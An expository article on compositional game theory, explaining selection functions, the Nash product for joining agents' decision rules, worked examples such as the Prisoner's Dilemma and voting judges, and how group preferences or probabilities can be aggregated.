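# Joining decision-making agents: how models of single agents combine into games

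## What does it mean to join separate decision-makers into one system?

In both decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything that selects among options, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Decision theory is the study of how a single agent should choose when its situation is fixed, while game theory covers the choices of several agents when the result for each depends on what the others do. According to Stockholm University, a lone decision-maker relies on an understanding of the world, while the participants in a game rely on beliefs about what the others will choose.

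The two fields have common roots. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book by von Neumann and Morgenstern that founded game theory, traces its problems on the first page to earlier attempts to describe exactly how an individual pursues the greatest utility (a number for how good a result is for someone). Yet a textbook game is usually one object, with the players, their moves and their rewards all written down together, which makes it surprisingly hard to build a game from separate descriptions of its players. Suppose a modeller has good descriptions of two bidders at an auction, each drawn up without the other in mind. Can the modeller connect the two descriptions and work out what happens, or does each need rewriting to account for the other bidder?

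### One agent and its context

An agent chooses from a set of options. The *context* is the function that gives the outcome the agent would get from each option, with everything else fixed. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of someone booking a flight between two cities. The options are the available flights. If the traveller looks only at cost, the outcomes are prices and the context is the price list. If the number of stops matters too, each outcome is a price and a number of stops. *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* uses "task" for what most of this literature calls a context.

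A *payoff* is a number attached to an outcome, higher when the outcome is better for the agent. A maximising agent picks an option whose payoff is as high as any on offer, and *argmax* is the operation that finds such options. If X is the set of options and p(x) is the payoff from option x, then

argmax(p) = {x in X : p(x) ≥ p(x′) for every x′ in X}.

Argmax returns a set because options can tie. If three flights cost £90, £120 and £90, and the traveller's payoff is the negative of the price, argmax returns both £90 flights, and the traveller can take either. The same model also covers uncertainty: when an option leads to a gamble, the modeller treats the whole gamble as the outcome and usually takes its average payoff, weighted by probability.

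### When the others make the context

The traveller's context is fixed in advance, because the airline has published its prices and nothing the traveller thinks will change them. In a game, the context is not fixed in this way, as a small example from *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) shows.

Three judges vote at the same time for one of two contestants, A or B, and the majority wins. If the first judge votes for A and the third for B, the second judge's vote decides the contest. If the first and third both vote for A, the second judge faces a different context, in which A wins either way. The judge, the options and the voting rule are the same in both cases, so whether the second judge's vote can change the result depends only on the other two votes.

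Under minority rule, the second judge can face a context in which a vote for A elects B and a vote for B elects A, which never happens under majority rule. So a description of the judge that covers every context also applies to contests the judge has not yet been part of.

Several more terms follow from this. A *strategy* is an agent's complete plan for playing; in a game where everyone moves once and at the same time, it is just an option. A *strategy profile* is a list with one strategy for each agent. Take any profile, hold everyone's strategy in place except one agent's, and the result is that agent's context. A *best response* is a choice that the agent's rule accepts in that context. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every agent's strategy is a best response to the others. For two maximisers with strategies y₁ and y₂ and payoffs k₁ and k₂, this comes to two conditions that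 must hold together:

y₁ is in argmax k₁(–, y₂), and y₂ is in argmax k₂(y₁, –).

The dash marks the place where an agent tries out its own options. The first agent's context contains y₂, and the second agent's context contains y₁, so neither context is settled until both choices are. An equilibrium is a set of choices that creates the contexts in which those same choices are acceptable. The definition doesn't cover how the agents reach an equilibrium, or whether they do.

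The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thought that joining decision-makers into one system requires no new kind of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes a 1996 passage in which he groups other agents' acts with chance events and natural disasters, as "just facts about an uncertain world". If he is right, an agent can form beliefs about what others will do and then choose by the same decision rule it uses elsewhere. The difficulty is in forming those beliefs, because a rival, unlike a storm, has expectations about whoever is predicting it.

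### Two games

Two small games show most of what happens when agents interact. The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

We can find the equilibria by writing out the contexts. If Column cooperates, Row's options are worth 2 (for C) and 3 (for D), so argmax returns D. If Column defects, they are worth 0 and 1, and argmax returns D again. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. Defecting is therefore each player's only best response whatever the other does, and (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium. Both players get 1 there, although both would get 2 at (C, C).

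The second game is Matching Pennies. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. One player, the matcher, gets 1 if the coins match, the other gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0.

| | Other shows heads | Other shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

When both players choose heads, the matcher's opponent does better by switching to tails. The matcher then does better by switching to tails too. Now the opponent prefers heads, and once the opponent switches, so does the matcher, which returns them to both choosing heads. This cycle passes through all four cells, and in each one a player gains by switching, so no profile of definite choices is an equilibrium.

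Randomising fixes this. If each player shows heads with probability one half, either option is worth one half to the opponent, and neither player can gain by switching. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the practical reason to randomise is that an opponent who can predict which side you will show will beat you. Theorists still disagree about what a randomised strategy represents. It might be a decision to leave the choice to a random device, or it might represent the opponent's uncertainty about a definite choice.

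### Modularity, and what it asks of a decision rule

The hope of joining agents without rewriting them comes from software, where programmers have pursued modularity for decades. Jackson (2026), in *modularity in software*, lists its benefits: programmers can write modules independently, reuse them for familiar functions, and keep a change to one function in one place. Jackson describes two ways to lose modularity. A programmer can put two functions in one module, so that nobody can reuse either alone, or spread one function across several modules, so that a single change requires edits to all of them. Essence of Software's *Why modularity matters* describes the effect on users, who have to understand a second part of the program to understand the first, and then a third.

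*Compositionality* is a stricter idea. It requires that one can work out a description of the whole from descriptions of the parts and the way they are joined. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) gives some standard cases. The truth of "A and B" follows from the truth of A and the truth of B, and the effect of running one program and then another follows from the effects of the two programs. In a 2017 essay quoted in Squishy Computer's *Where to draw the line?*, Jules Hedges, who worked on all of these game theory papers, describes compositionality as the ability to work with an object "after intentionally forgetting how it was built". One remembers only the interface, which must stay about equally simple as the system grows.

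An agent's natural interface is its context. To keep the agent's decision procedure intact, the modeller must write its rule once and leave it unchanged when other agents are added. The rule must give an answer in every context the agent could face, including contexts that don't arise in any game being studied. An agent that maximises when alone but follows the instruction "play your part of the Nash equilibrium" in a group fails this test, because that instruction refers to the whole game and to everyone else's payoffs. The agent's behaviour may change by any amount, provided that the change comes through the context. Hedges and colleagues mean this when they say they want to describe a player's motives "irrespective of how many players are around".

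In their earlier paper, *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014), Hedges, Oliva and colleagues split every game into an outcome function, which holds the rules of the game, and one decision rule per player. Their example is the Battle of the Sexes, a textbook game in which a couple have agreed to meet but neither can remember whether they chose the ballet or the football. The wife prefers ballet and the husband football, but both would rather be together than apart. Adding a third option, the cinema, expands the payoff table from four cells to nine but does not change the decision rules, because each player still maximises their own payoff. If the husband goes to the cinema, the wife's options are worth 2 (ballet), 2 (cinema) and 0 (football), so her argmax returns both ballet and cinema.

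The enlarged game has four equilibria. The couple meet in three of them, but in the fourth she goes to the ballet while he watches the football. Keeping the rules intact therefore does not guarantee a single prediction or a good outcome.

### Why many thought it could not work for games

Working out a group's behaviour from its members is harder than swapping in a new payoff table, and game theorists had good reasons to doubt that it could be done.

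In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents who each maximise their own payoff both defect. A single agent that chose both moves to maximise the total payoff would cooperate on both sides, because the totals are 4 for (C, C), 3 when exactly one player defects and 2 for (D, D). An agent with any other objective that rises with each player's payoff would also reject (D, D), because (C, C) gives each player a higher payoff. Joining two maximisers therefore does not produce a maximiser of anything they jointly want, and Ghani and colleagues conclude that maximising behaviour is not compositional.

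The other reason is repetition. A strategy that is optimal in one game need not be part of an optimal strategy in a larger game that contains the first. Ghani and colleagues give the example of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that after each round the players meet again with probability nine tenths, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. Each plans to cooperate until the other defects, and then to defect for good. A player who keeps to the plan expects 2 a round, or 20 in all. A player who defects now gets 3, then at most 1 in each of the nine further rounds expected, or at most 12 in all. The same comparison applies in every later round, so waiting before defecting does not help. Neither player gains by leaving the plan, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. (With these payoffs, it remains one as long as the chance of another round is at least one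 half.) Someone who knew only that the single round has one equilibrium, (D, D), could not derive this one from it.

Computer scientists call such behaviour emergent because it appears in the large system but not in its parts. *On compositionality* (2018), a Lambda the Ultimate discussion of the 2017 essay, presents compositional and emergent systems as opposites and quotes Hedges calling compositionality "extremely delicate". A field whose best-known example is an emergent effect therefore seems an unpromising place for compositionality. Ghani and colleagues report that when they presented their work, one economist in the audience exclaimed "This can't be done!" and another called it "a conjuring trick".

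In both arguments, the economists start with a game whose payoffs are fixed, keep only its solution, and then look for the solution of a larger game. This proves that solutions alone don't carry enough information to be combined, but leaves open whether a richer description of the parts would. Ghani and colleagues noticed that the rest of a system can affect a component's choices only through the payoffs that come back to it, so they describe each component by the choices it would accept under each possible payoff function. For a single agent, this description is a *selection function*, a rule such as argmax that takes any payoff function and returns a set of acceptable options. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) still uses selection functions as the simple model of compositional game theory. To join agents, the model also needs an operation that combines two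 selection functions into a third without changing either.

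## How can decision rules be joined without changing any of them?

With X for the agent's set of options and R for the set of outcomes, a context is a function k from X to R, and a selection function has the form

ε : (X → R) → P(X),

where P(X) is the collection of all subsets of X. The set ε(k) contains the options that the agent might choose in context k, with no indication of which is more likely. Hedges (2016), in *Towards compositional game theory*, has a slogan for this: "to know an agent is to know her preferred moves in every context".

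The idea comes from proof theory, the branch of logic that studies the structure of mathematical proofs. Martin Escardó and Paulo Oliva introduced selection functions there and discovered their connection with games, mainly those in which players take turns. Their rules returned a single option. Hedges and colleagues let the rules return sets of options and used them for games in which everyone moves at once. Cleo Nardo's *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* (2023) is an informal exposition of the same theory, with some extensions.

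### Some rules besides argmax

Argmax is one selection function among many. The table gives it alongside four others.

| Rule | Options returned in context k |
|---|---|
| Argmax | every x with k(x) ≥ k(x′) for all x′ |
| Satisficing, with anchor s | every x with k(x) ≥ k(s) |
| Fixed choice of c | c, whatever k is |
| Fix | every x with k(x) = x, or all options if there are none |
| Anti-fix | every x with k(x) ≠ x, or all options if there are none |

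A satisficer accepts any option at least as good as its anchor, a particular option such as the default or "do nothing". A fixed-choice agent ignores its context, like a player who defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Modellers can also use this rule for a part of the world that isn't an agent. Other rules are easy to write down. Hedges and colleagues describe a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine on the menu. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) uses a relaxed argmax, which accepts any option whose payoff is within a set margin of the best.

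Fix and anti-fix apply when options and outcomes are the same kind of thing. Suppose one of the three judges doesn't mind who wins but wants to have voted for the winner. If the other two judges split their votes, then k(A) = A and k(B) = B, and fix returns both options. If the other two both vote for A, then k(A) = k(B) = A, and fix returns only A. Hedges and colleagues call such a judge Keynesian, because Keynes compared investors to people who try to guess the winner of a beauty contest. A judge with the anti-fix rule wants to be in the minority, and Hedges calls this judge a punk.

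No ranking of the two contestants could produce the Keynesian judge's behaviour. When the other two judges vote for A, A wins however the Keynesian judge votes, yet fix selects only one of the judge's two options. Argmax always selects both or neither of two options with the same outcome.

The clause "or all options if there are none" covers contexts in which the agent can't get what it wants. Hedges reasons that an agent in this position is indifferent, so any choice should satisfy it. Without the clause, the rule would return the empty set in these contexts, so no choice would be acceptable.

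### The Nash product

Suppose one agent has options X and rule ε, and another has options Y and rule δ. A game between them is a function q that maps each pair of choices (x, y) to an outcome q₁(x, y) for the first agent and q₂(x, y) for the second. To join the rules, the modeller tests each pair in turn.

Hold y fixed and let the first agent's choice vary. This gives the function q₁(–, y), which is a context of exactly the kind that ε takes as input. Apply ε to it and check whether x is in the set that comes back. Then hold x fixed, apply δ to the second agent's context q₂(x, –), and check whether y is in that set. If the pair passes both checks, keep it. In symbols,

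(ε ⊗ δ)(q) = {(x, y) : x ∈ ε(q₁(–, y)) and y ∈ δ(q₂(x, –))}.

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) calls this operation the Nash product, and Nardo calls it the "nash sum". The "product of selection functions" in *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) is a different operation, for agents who move one after another. The formula for the Nash product uses only the set that each rule returns for a given context, so the modeller never has to look inside a rule or change it.

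When both rules are argmax, the two conditions are the ones that define a Nash equilibrium, so the joined rule returns exactly the equilibria in definite choices. Ghani writes this as

Nash = argmax ⊗ argmax,

and concludes that Nash equilibrium is a derived concept and not a primitive one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the joined rule returns only (D, D), as before.

Hedges and colleagues call the pairs that pass under other rules *selection equilibria*. Several familiar variants of Nash equilibrium are special cases. For example, if both agents use argmax with a margin, the Nash product gives the epsilon-equilibria of ordinary game theory, in which nobody can gain more than the margin by switching.

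The joined rule takes a function from pairs of choices to pairs of outcomes and returns a set of pairs of choices. It is therefore a selection function itself, so the modeller can join it to a third agent in the same way. When a reader asked whether this was rather trivial, Nardo agreed that the mathematics was, but said it showed which description of an agent to use. If we described each agent by a utility function, or by the outcomes it would accept, the equilibria between two agents would not be the same kind of object as those descriptions, and we could not repeat the operation.

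Equilibrium in this sense requires only that each agent's choice is acceptable in the context that the agent actually faces. Nardo points out that the definition does not involve beliefs or common knowledge that the players are rational. An economist might explain why the agents' choices are acceptable by the players' reasoning, a biologist by natural selection and a machine learning engineer by training. However, Hedges notes that theorists who use an equilibrium to predict real behaviour normally assume common knowledge of the rules and of everyone's rationality. This is compatible with Nardo's point about the definition, because Hedges's remark is about when to expect agents to satisfy it.

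The Nash product assumes that the agents choose separately. Capucci and colleagues describe it as a model of players who do not communicate, and contrast it with a single player who makes both choices to maximise the total payoff.

### A maximiser meets a satisficer

The Nash product accepts any two rules, so the players can use different ones. Suppose Row is a maximiser and Column is a satisficer whose anchor is C, and they play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. If Row cooperates, Column gets 2 from C and 3 from D. If Row defects, Column gets 0 from C and 1 from D. Column accepts any option that pays at least as much as C, so it accepts both C and D in either context. Row's argmax still returns only D. The pairs that both rules accept are therefore (D, C) and (D, D).

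In (D, C), Column gets 0, the lowest payoff in the table. Column is a satisficer anchored at cooperation, and its rule compares only the options available given Row's move. Once Row has defected, cooperating is worth 0, so Column's standard is 0 rather than the 2 that mutual cooperation brings.

If Column's anchor is D instead, C falls short in both contexts and Column accepts only D. The only result is then (D, D), as with two maximisers. So nobody could tell this satisficer from a maximiser by watching it play the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the two could behave differently in a game with a third option better than D.

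Two satisficers who are both anchored at C accept every option in every context, so all four cells of the table are now equilibria, including mutual cooperation. The Nash product excludes an outcome only when at least one player's rule rejects it.

### Coordination and its opposite

Fix and anti-fix give three more cases. Hedges and colleagues describe two strangers who want to meet in New York and can each go to Grand Central Terminal or the Empire State Building. Each cares only about being where the other is, so we can take each stranger's outcome to be the other's location. If the second stranger goes to Grand Central, the first faces a constant context, because the outcome is Grand Central whatever the first does. Fix returns the option that equals the outcome it leads to, which here is Grand Central.

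When both strangers use fix, a pair of choices passes if the strangers go to the same place. There are two such pairs, one for each meeting place. The Nash product includes both pairs, so the strangers still have a coordination problem.

When both strangers use anti-fix, each accepts only the place where the other is not. Again two pairs pass, and in both the strangers are in different places.

Finally, let the first agent use fix and the second anti-fix. The first accepts a pair of choices only if they match, and the second only if they differ, so no pair satisfies both. This is Matching Pennies without numerical payoffs, and the version with payoffs had no equilibrium in definite choices either. Hedges and colleagues remark that penalty kicks in football have the same structure, and that the payoffs there only record who wins. Fix and anti-fix each return at least one option in every context.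 This is one of several properties that agents can lose when they are joined, and the joined rule here can return none.

### Changing one rule at a time

An example with three judges shows what leaving the other rules alone means in practice. Hedges and colleagues keep majority voting throughout and change only the judges. In the table below, AAB means the first two judges vote for A and the third votes for B.

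| Rules of the three judges | Votes that every rule accepts |
|---|---|
| prefers A, prefers A, prefers B | AAA, AAB, BBB |
| prefers A, fix, fix | AAA, ABB, BAA, BBB |
| fix, fix, fix | AAA, BBB |
| anti-fix, anti-fix, anti-fix | all six split votes |

The modeller gets from the first row to the second by replacing two rules and applying the test again. With a payoff table, the modeller would have to work out for each of the eight combinations of votes whether the second and third judges had voted for the winner, then enter the new numbers by hand.

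In two of the second row's equilibria, BAA and BBB, the first judge votes for B despite preferring A, because the other two votes settle the contest and either choice satisfies argmax. Hedges handles a similar case by narrowing one judge's rule so that the judge votes for their favourite whenever argmax allows it. Giving the first judge this narrower rule leaves only AAA and ABB, without changing the other two judges' rules.

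The third row also shows why a rule should return options rather than outcomes. Hedges and colleagues consider a second definition of equilibrium, in which the test is whether each agent would accept the outcome. Suppose that all three judges want to vote for the winner and the votes are AAB. A wins, and A would also win if the third judge chose acceptably by voting for A. The third judge therefore passes the test on outcomes despite having voted for the loser. All eight combinations are equilibria under this definition, so it is useless for describing coordination. AAB fails the test on options, because B is not in the set that the third judge's rule returns.

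The two definitions always agree for maximisers, which may be why the difference was easy to miss. Hedges and colleagues say their intuition misled them until they wrote a program that found equilibria by trying every profile.

### Why the order of joining does not matter

Suppose there is a third agent, with options Z and rule γ. The modeller could join the first two agents and then add the third, or join the last two and then add the first.

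On the first route, a triple (x, y, z) passes if the pair (x, y) passes the joined test with z fixed, and z passes γ's test with x and y fixed. The pair (x, y) passes the joined test exactly when x passes ε's test with y and z fixed, and y passes δ's test with x and z fixed. So there are three conditions, one per agent, each with the other agents' choices fixed. The other route leads to the same three conditions. All three must hold together, so their order doesn't matter. The Nash product is therefore associative and commutative (apart from the order in which we list the agents), which is why Nardo calls it a sum.

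By the same reasoning, an ordinary decision problem is a one-player game. With one agent, there is one condition and no other choices to hold fixed, so the game is a context and its equilibria are the options that the agent's rule accepts.

A game with no agents is a single outcome. Its only strategy profile is the empty list, which passes because there are no conditions to check. Joining this empty game to another game changes nothing, like adding zero to a number.

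Nardo adds that the definition still works for infinitely many players, as in Robert Aumann's 1964 model of a market with a continuum of traders. Any number of joined agents together form one selection function, so a definition or theorem about one selection function also applies to them.

### Should preferences go in the rule or in the context?

So far argmax has acted on payoffs, which means that the context already contains some information about what the agent wants. The modeller can also let the context return physical outcomes and put the agent's preferences into the rule. Suppose that option x leads to a state of the world w(x), and that u(w) measures how much the agent likes state w. On the first approach the context is the combined function u(w(–)) and the rule is plain argmax. On the second, the context is w alone and the rule is

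argmaxᵤ(w) = {x : u(w(x)) ≥ u(w(x′)) for every x′ in X}.

The two approaches always return the same options. They differ in where the modeller stores the information.

Hedges and colleagues take the second approach in a version of the Battle of the Sexes with no payoffs, where the outcome is just a record of who went where. The wife's rule selects options that put the couple together at the ballet or, if there are none, options that put them together elsewhere. The husband's rule is the same, but with football in place of ballet. Joining the two rules gives two equilibria, one with both at the ballet and one with both at the football.

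Suppose the couple now agree that if he goes to the football and finds she isn't there, he must go to the ballet and meet her. This changes the game but neither decision rule. The profile in which both choose football is no longer an equilibrium, because when he chooses football, she can choose the ballet and he will follow, so her rule accepts only the ballet. The two profiles in which she chooses the ballet and he chooses either option are equilibria, and both end with the couple together at the ballet. The agreement sounds neutral, but it gives her what she wants in both equilibria. We can work this out without assigning numbers to how much either of them enjoys each outcome.

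Nardo also keeps preferences in the decision rules. In one example, a maximiser, a satisficer and a quantiliser (an agent that picks from the top fraction of its options) each order from a menu, and a barman mixes the three orders into one cocktail. The game is the barman's recipe for combining the orders, and each customer's tastes are part of that customer's decision rule.

Nardo's main argument for this approach is that it lets investigators study the two parts separately. To find the context, an investigator examines the environment and works out what each option would lead to. To find the rule, the investigator puts the agent in different environments and records what it chooses. If the context returns payoffs, neither part can be studied without the other. An investigator who doesn't know a robot's preferences can't write down its context, and can't vary the context in an experiment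 either, because part of it is inside the robot. Nardo concedes that this matters little when the preferences are obvious, as with a chess player who wants to give checkmate. It matters more for AI systems, whose preferences are often what the investigator is trying to find out.

On this view, a utility function is something to discover about an agent. Saying that an agent has utility function u means that its rule is argmaxᵤ, which the agent's choices could show to be false. This also explains why utility functions are never unique. If we double every value of u and add five, the new function's argmax returns the same options, so both functions describe the same rule.

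Nardo also claims a computational advantage, because a program can store a finite list of physical outcomes exactly, while a real number may need infinitely many digits. This is the weakest part of the case. One reader replied that a utility function over finitely many outcomes also needs only finitely many digits.

The separation also makes an agent's rule harder to infer from observation. An agent with three options and ten possible outcomes can face 10³, or 1,000, different contexts, and a single observation reveals only one member of the set that the rule returns in one of them. An investigator will therefore have to guess most of the rule from a small sample. One way to do so is to assume that the agent maximises some utility function, which is part of why some critics think that utility functions were enough all along.

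## Is a group of agents itself an agent?

In one sense, a group of agents is always an agent. The Nash product of two selection functions is another selection function, so a group has the same mathematical form as its members. A class of objects is *closed* under an operation if combining its members always gives another member. Whole numbers are closed under addition but not under division, and selection functions are closed under the Nash product.

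Having the right form doesn't make a group an agent in the usual sense, though. People usually use "agent" to mean something that has goals and acts on them, and only some selection functions fit that description. A group can fail to fit it even when every member does.

### What a group can lose

A maximiser with finitely many options always has an acceptable one, but two maximisers playing Matching Pennies have no acceptable pair of definite choices. Two people who play the game will still show some pair of coins, and every pair contradicts the joined rule, so the rule fails as a model of a single agent. Adding a third player can't fix this without changing the first two players' payoffs, because joining another agent adds a condition and removes none.

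*Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* says the definition of a selection function has to allow it to return no options (the empty set), because otherwise joining two agents could produce something that isn't an agent.

A group of maximisers can also fail to maximise anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the joined rule accepts only (D, D), although both players prefer (C, C). This alone does not prove that the group has no utility function, because a strange one that ranks a payoff of 1 each highest would fit. To rule that out, we need a second game, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs swapped between the two cells where the players choose differently.

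| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, C is now worth 2 to Row and D is worth 0. If Column defects, C is worth 3 and D is worth 1. Row's argmax returns C in both cases, and so does Column's, so the group accepts only (C, C).

In both games, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each player 1. A maximiser that picked (D, D) in the original game and (C, C) in the new one would have to rank these two outcomes in opposite orders. No fixed utility function can do this, even one that depends on the players' moves as well as their payoffs. Whether the group selects (C, C) or (D, D) depends on the payoffs of the other two outcomes, which it selects in neither game.

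The third property that can be lost is consequentialism. A selection function is *consequentialist* if it judges options only by their outcomes, so that two options with the same outcome are either both acceptable or both not. Argmax has this property, but Nardo shows that a pair of maximisers can lack it. In his example, Angelica is babysitting her cousin Tommy, and each has a cookie. If she is awake while he sleeps, she steals his. If he is awake while she sleeps, he causes mayhem and both get into trouble. Otherwise each keeps one cookie. We score each child by the number of cookies they end up with, or −1 if they get into trouble, and list Angelica's payoff first.

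| | Tommy awake | Tommy asleep |
|---|---|---|
| **Angelica awake** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Angelica asleep** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The cell where both are awake is an equilibrium, because Angelica's payoff would drop from 1 to −1 if she fell asleep, and Tommy's would drop from 1 to 0 if he did. The cell where both are asleep is not an equilibrium, because Angelica could wake up and take the second cookie. Each player gets one cookie in both cells, but the group accepts only the first.

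Nardo wonders whether this example shows something deep about groups of consequentialists behaving like deontologists, who judge acts by rules rather than results. That probably reads too much into the example. Neither child follows a rule, and the outcome where both are asleep fails only because of what Angelica would get by waking.

### Would utility functions have been enough?

One reader of Nardo's posts doubted that game theory needed this more general account of agents. The reader argued that an ordinary maximiser with a suitable utility function could produce most of the behaviour the account allows, particularly if agents may have limited information. This raises the question of what the general account can do that maximisers cannot.

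The reader is largely right about individual agents. The Keynesian judge wants to have voted for the winner. No ranking of the contestants explains this judge's choices, but a utility function over both the vote and the winner does, by scoring 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. If no vote can match, all votes score 0, so the judge accepts any of them, as the fix rule requires. The same approach works for the judge who wants to be in the minority and for an agent that always makes the same choice. It also makes the two children consequentialist as a group, if the outcome records who was awake. Nardo accepts this, and says that whether an agent is a consequentialist depends heavily on which consequences the modeller tracks.

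The trick doesn't work for every individual agent. Suppose a satisficer accepts any option worth at least as much as its anchor, A, and options A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3. The satisficer accepts all three, so B and C would need equal utility. If A's value rises to 3, the satisficer still accepts C but rejects B, so C would need a higher utility than B, even though neither option's value has changed.

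The two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma show that the trick fails for groups. A utility function that depends on the entire context can reproduce any rule that always accepts something, by giving 1 to every option the rule accepts in that context and 0 to the rest. But such a function only copies the rule's answers, so it explains nothing about what the agent wants. It also can't reproduce the group's rule in Matching Pennies, where the group accepts none of the four cells and a maximiser would have to accept at least one.

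Nardo's reply to doubts of this kind is that joining maximisers does not always produce a maximiser. This is correct, but it shows only that modellers need the wider class to describe groups in the same terms as their members, not that real people or machines are anything other than maximisers. An economist can still model every individual as a maximiser and treat equilibrium as a separate concept, as textbooks do. This requires two kinds of object, with separate theorems for each, but that is a small drawback for someone who never needs to treat a group as one player in a larger game.

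*Hierarchical Agency*, an essay on systems whose parts are themselves agents, first requires that agents at every level have the same type, so a group of agents must itself be an agent. The Nash product meets this requirement, but a theory in which members vote and the result is a contract does not, because a contract is not an agent. The essay also requires that the objects at each level somehow represent intentions. The Nash product does badly here, since even a rock that stays put counts as a selection function. Other ways of forming a group give it something more like a will of its own, but they require the members to give something up.

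### Adding up the members' utilities

The classic proposal comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 asked what a group's preferences must look like if the group is as rational as its members. Suppose that the members and the group all rank lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

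U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

Because of the indifference condition, the group's valuation of a lottery can depend only on the list of the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and the group's must be too. For a biased coin, the halfway point is replaced by an average weighted by the coin's probabilities. The group's valuation must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in several ways.

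In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the group weights Row's payoff by w and Column's by 1 − w, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to the group, mutual defection is worth 1, and Row defecting alone is worth 3w. If w is between one third and two thirds, the group chooses mutual cooperation, which two separate maximisers could not reach. If w is above two thirds, the group has Row defect while Column cooperates, and Column gets nothing.

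So the members keep some influence over a common goal but give up their own decision rules. Row has to cooperate even though Row's own argmax returns only D. Harsanyi's theorem describes the preferences such a group would have, but it does not explain why Row would go along with the group's choice.

The weights also have to stay the same in every situation, which causes trouble when members differ in patience. Suppose one member halves the value of a reward for each year of delay, while another reduces it by only a tenth. With equal weights, the patient member's valuation of a reward ten years away counts over 350 times as much as the impatient member's. A plan made today therefore leaves decisions in year ten almost entirely to the patient member. If the group returned to equal weights when year ten arrived, it would abandon its plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time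 Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that, to stay consistent, the group needs goals that depend on its history.

Differences in belief are a bigger obstacle to treating a group as a single agent. Alice is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Bob is 90% sure that it won't. Both care only about money, so both want to bet £10 on it. But a group that adds up their money with equal weights is indifferent to the bet, whatever chance of rain it assumes, because the bet only moves £10 from one member to the other.

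Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases by assuming that everyone has the same beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) explains that even if members' beliefs about the uncertainty differ only slightly, a planner can be unable to respect all their preferences and be forced to judge everything by the preferences of just one member.

*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) avoids this problem by requiring the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the members agree on how likely each outcome is. The group can therefore reject the bet on rain even though Alice and Bob both want it. Under this weaker condition, the group's utility is still a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a combination of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one. Under some further conditions, the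 group averages the members' beliefs and rescales their utilities to the same range before adding them, so neither Alice nor Bob is a dictator.

These problems matter outside economics because researchers who want an AI system to serve many people often cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to have it maximise a weighted sum of those people's utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that other rules may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts the sum as an ideal.

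### Pooling the members' probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent's probabilities and utilities with a single probability distribution over outcomes. The agent gives high probability to the outcomes it tries to bring about, and its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They choose the logarithm because developers train most neural networks to maximise the log-probability of their training data.

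To form a group, one pools the members' distributions P₁, …, Pₙ, using weights β₁, …, βₙ that add up to one. There are two standard ways to do this:

linear pool: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

logarithmic pool: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. The logarithmic pool is Harsanyi's sum in another form, since taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities. It also gives each member a veto: if any member with positive weight assigns an outcome zero probability, so does the group. Under linear pooling, the others can outvote that member.

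Lee and colleagues then ask whether every member can gain by joining. A member gains if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. In the example below, two friends with equal weights choose a restaurant, and the probabilities follow the method in the paper's proof.

| Restaurant | First friend | Second friend | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
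| Italian | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Thai | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Indian | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

Alone, the first friend has an expected utility of −0.333. The logarithmic pool raises this to −0.204, and by symmetry the second friend gains equally. Each friend gives up most of the chance of eating at their own favourite restaurant but avoids most of the chance of eating at the other's, and they almost certainly eat at the one they both like. The linear pool lowers each friend's expected utility to −0.561, because under it they too often eat at a restaurant that one of them can't stand.

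Lee and colleagues prove both results in general. With three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which logarithmic pooling makes every member strictly better off. Under linear pooling, no member can gain unless another loses. They compare linear pooling to letting a randomly chosen member dictate the result.

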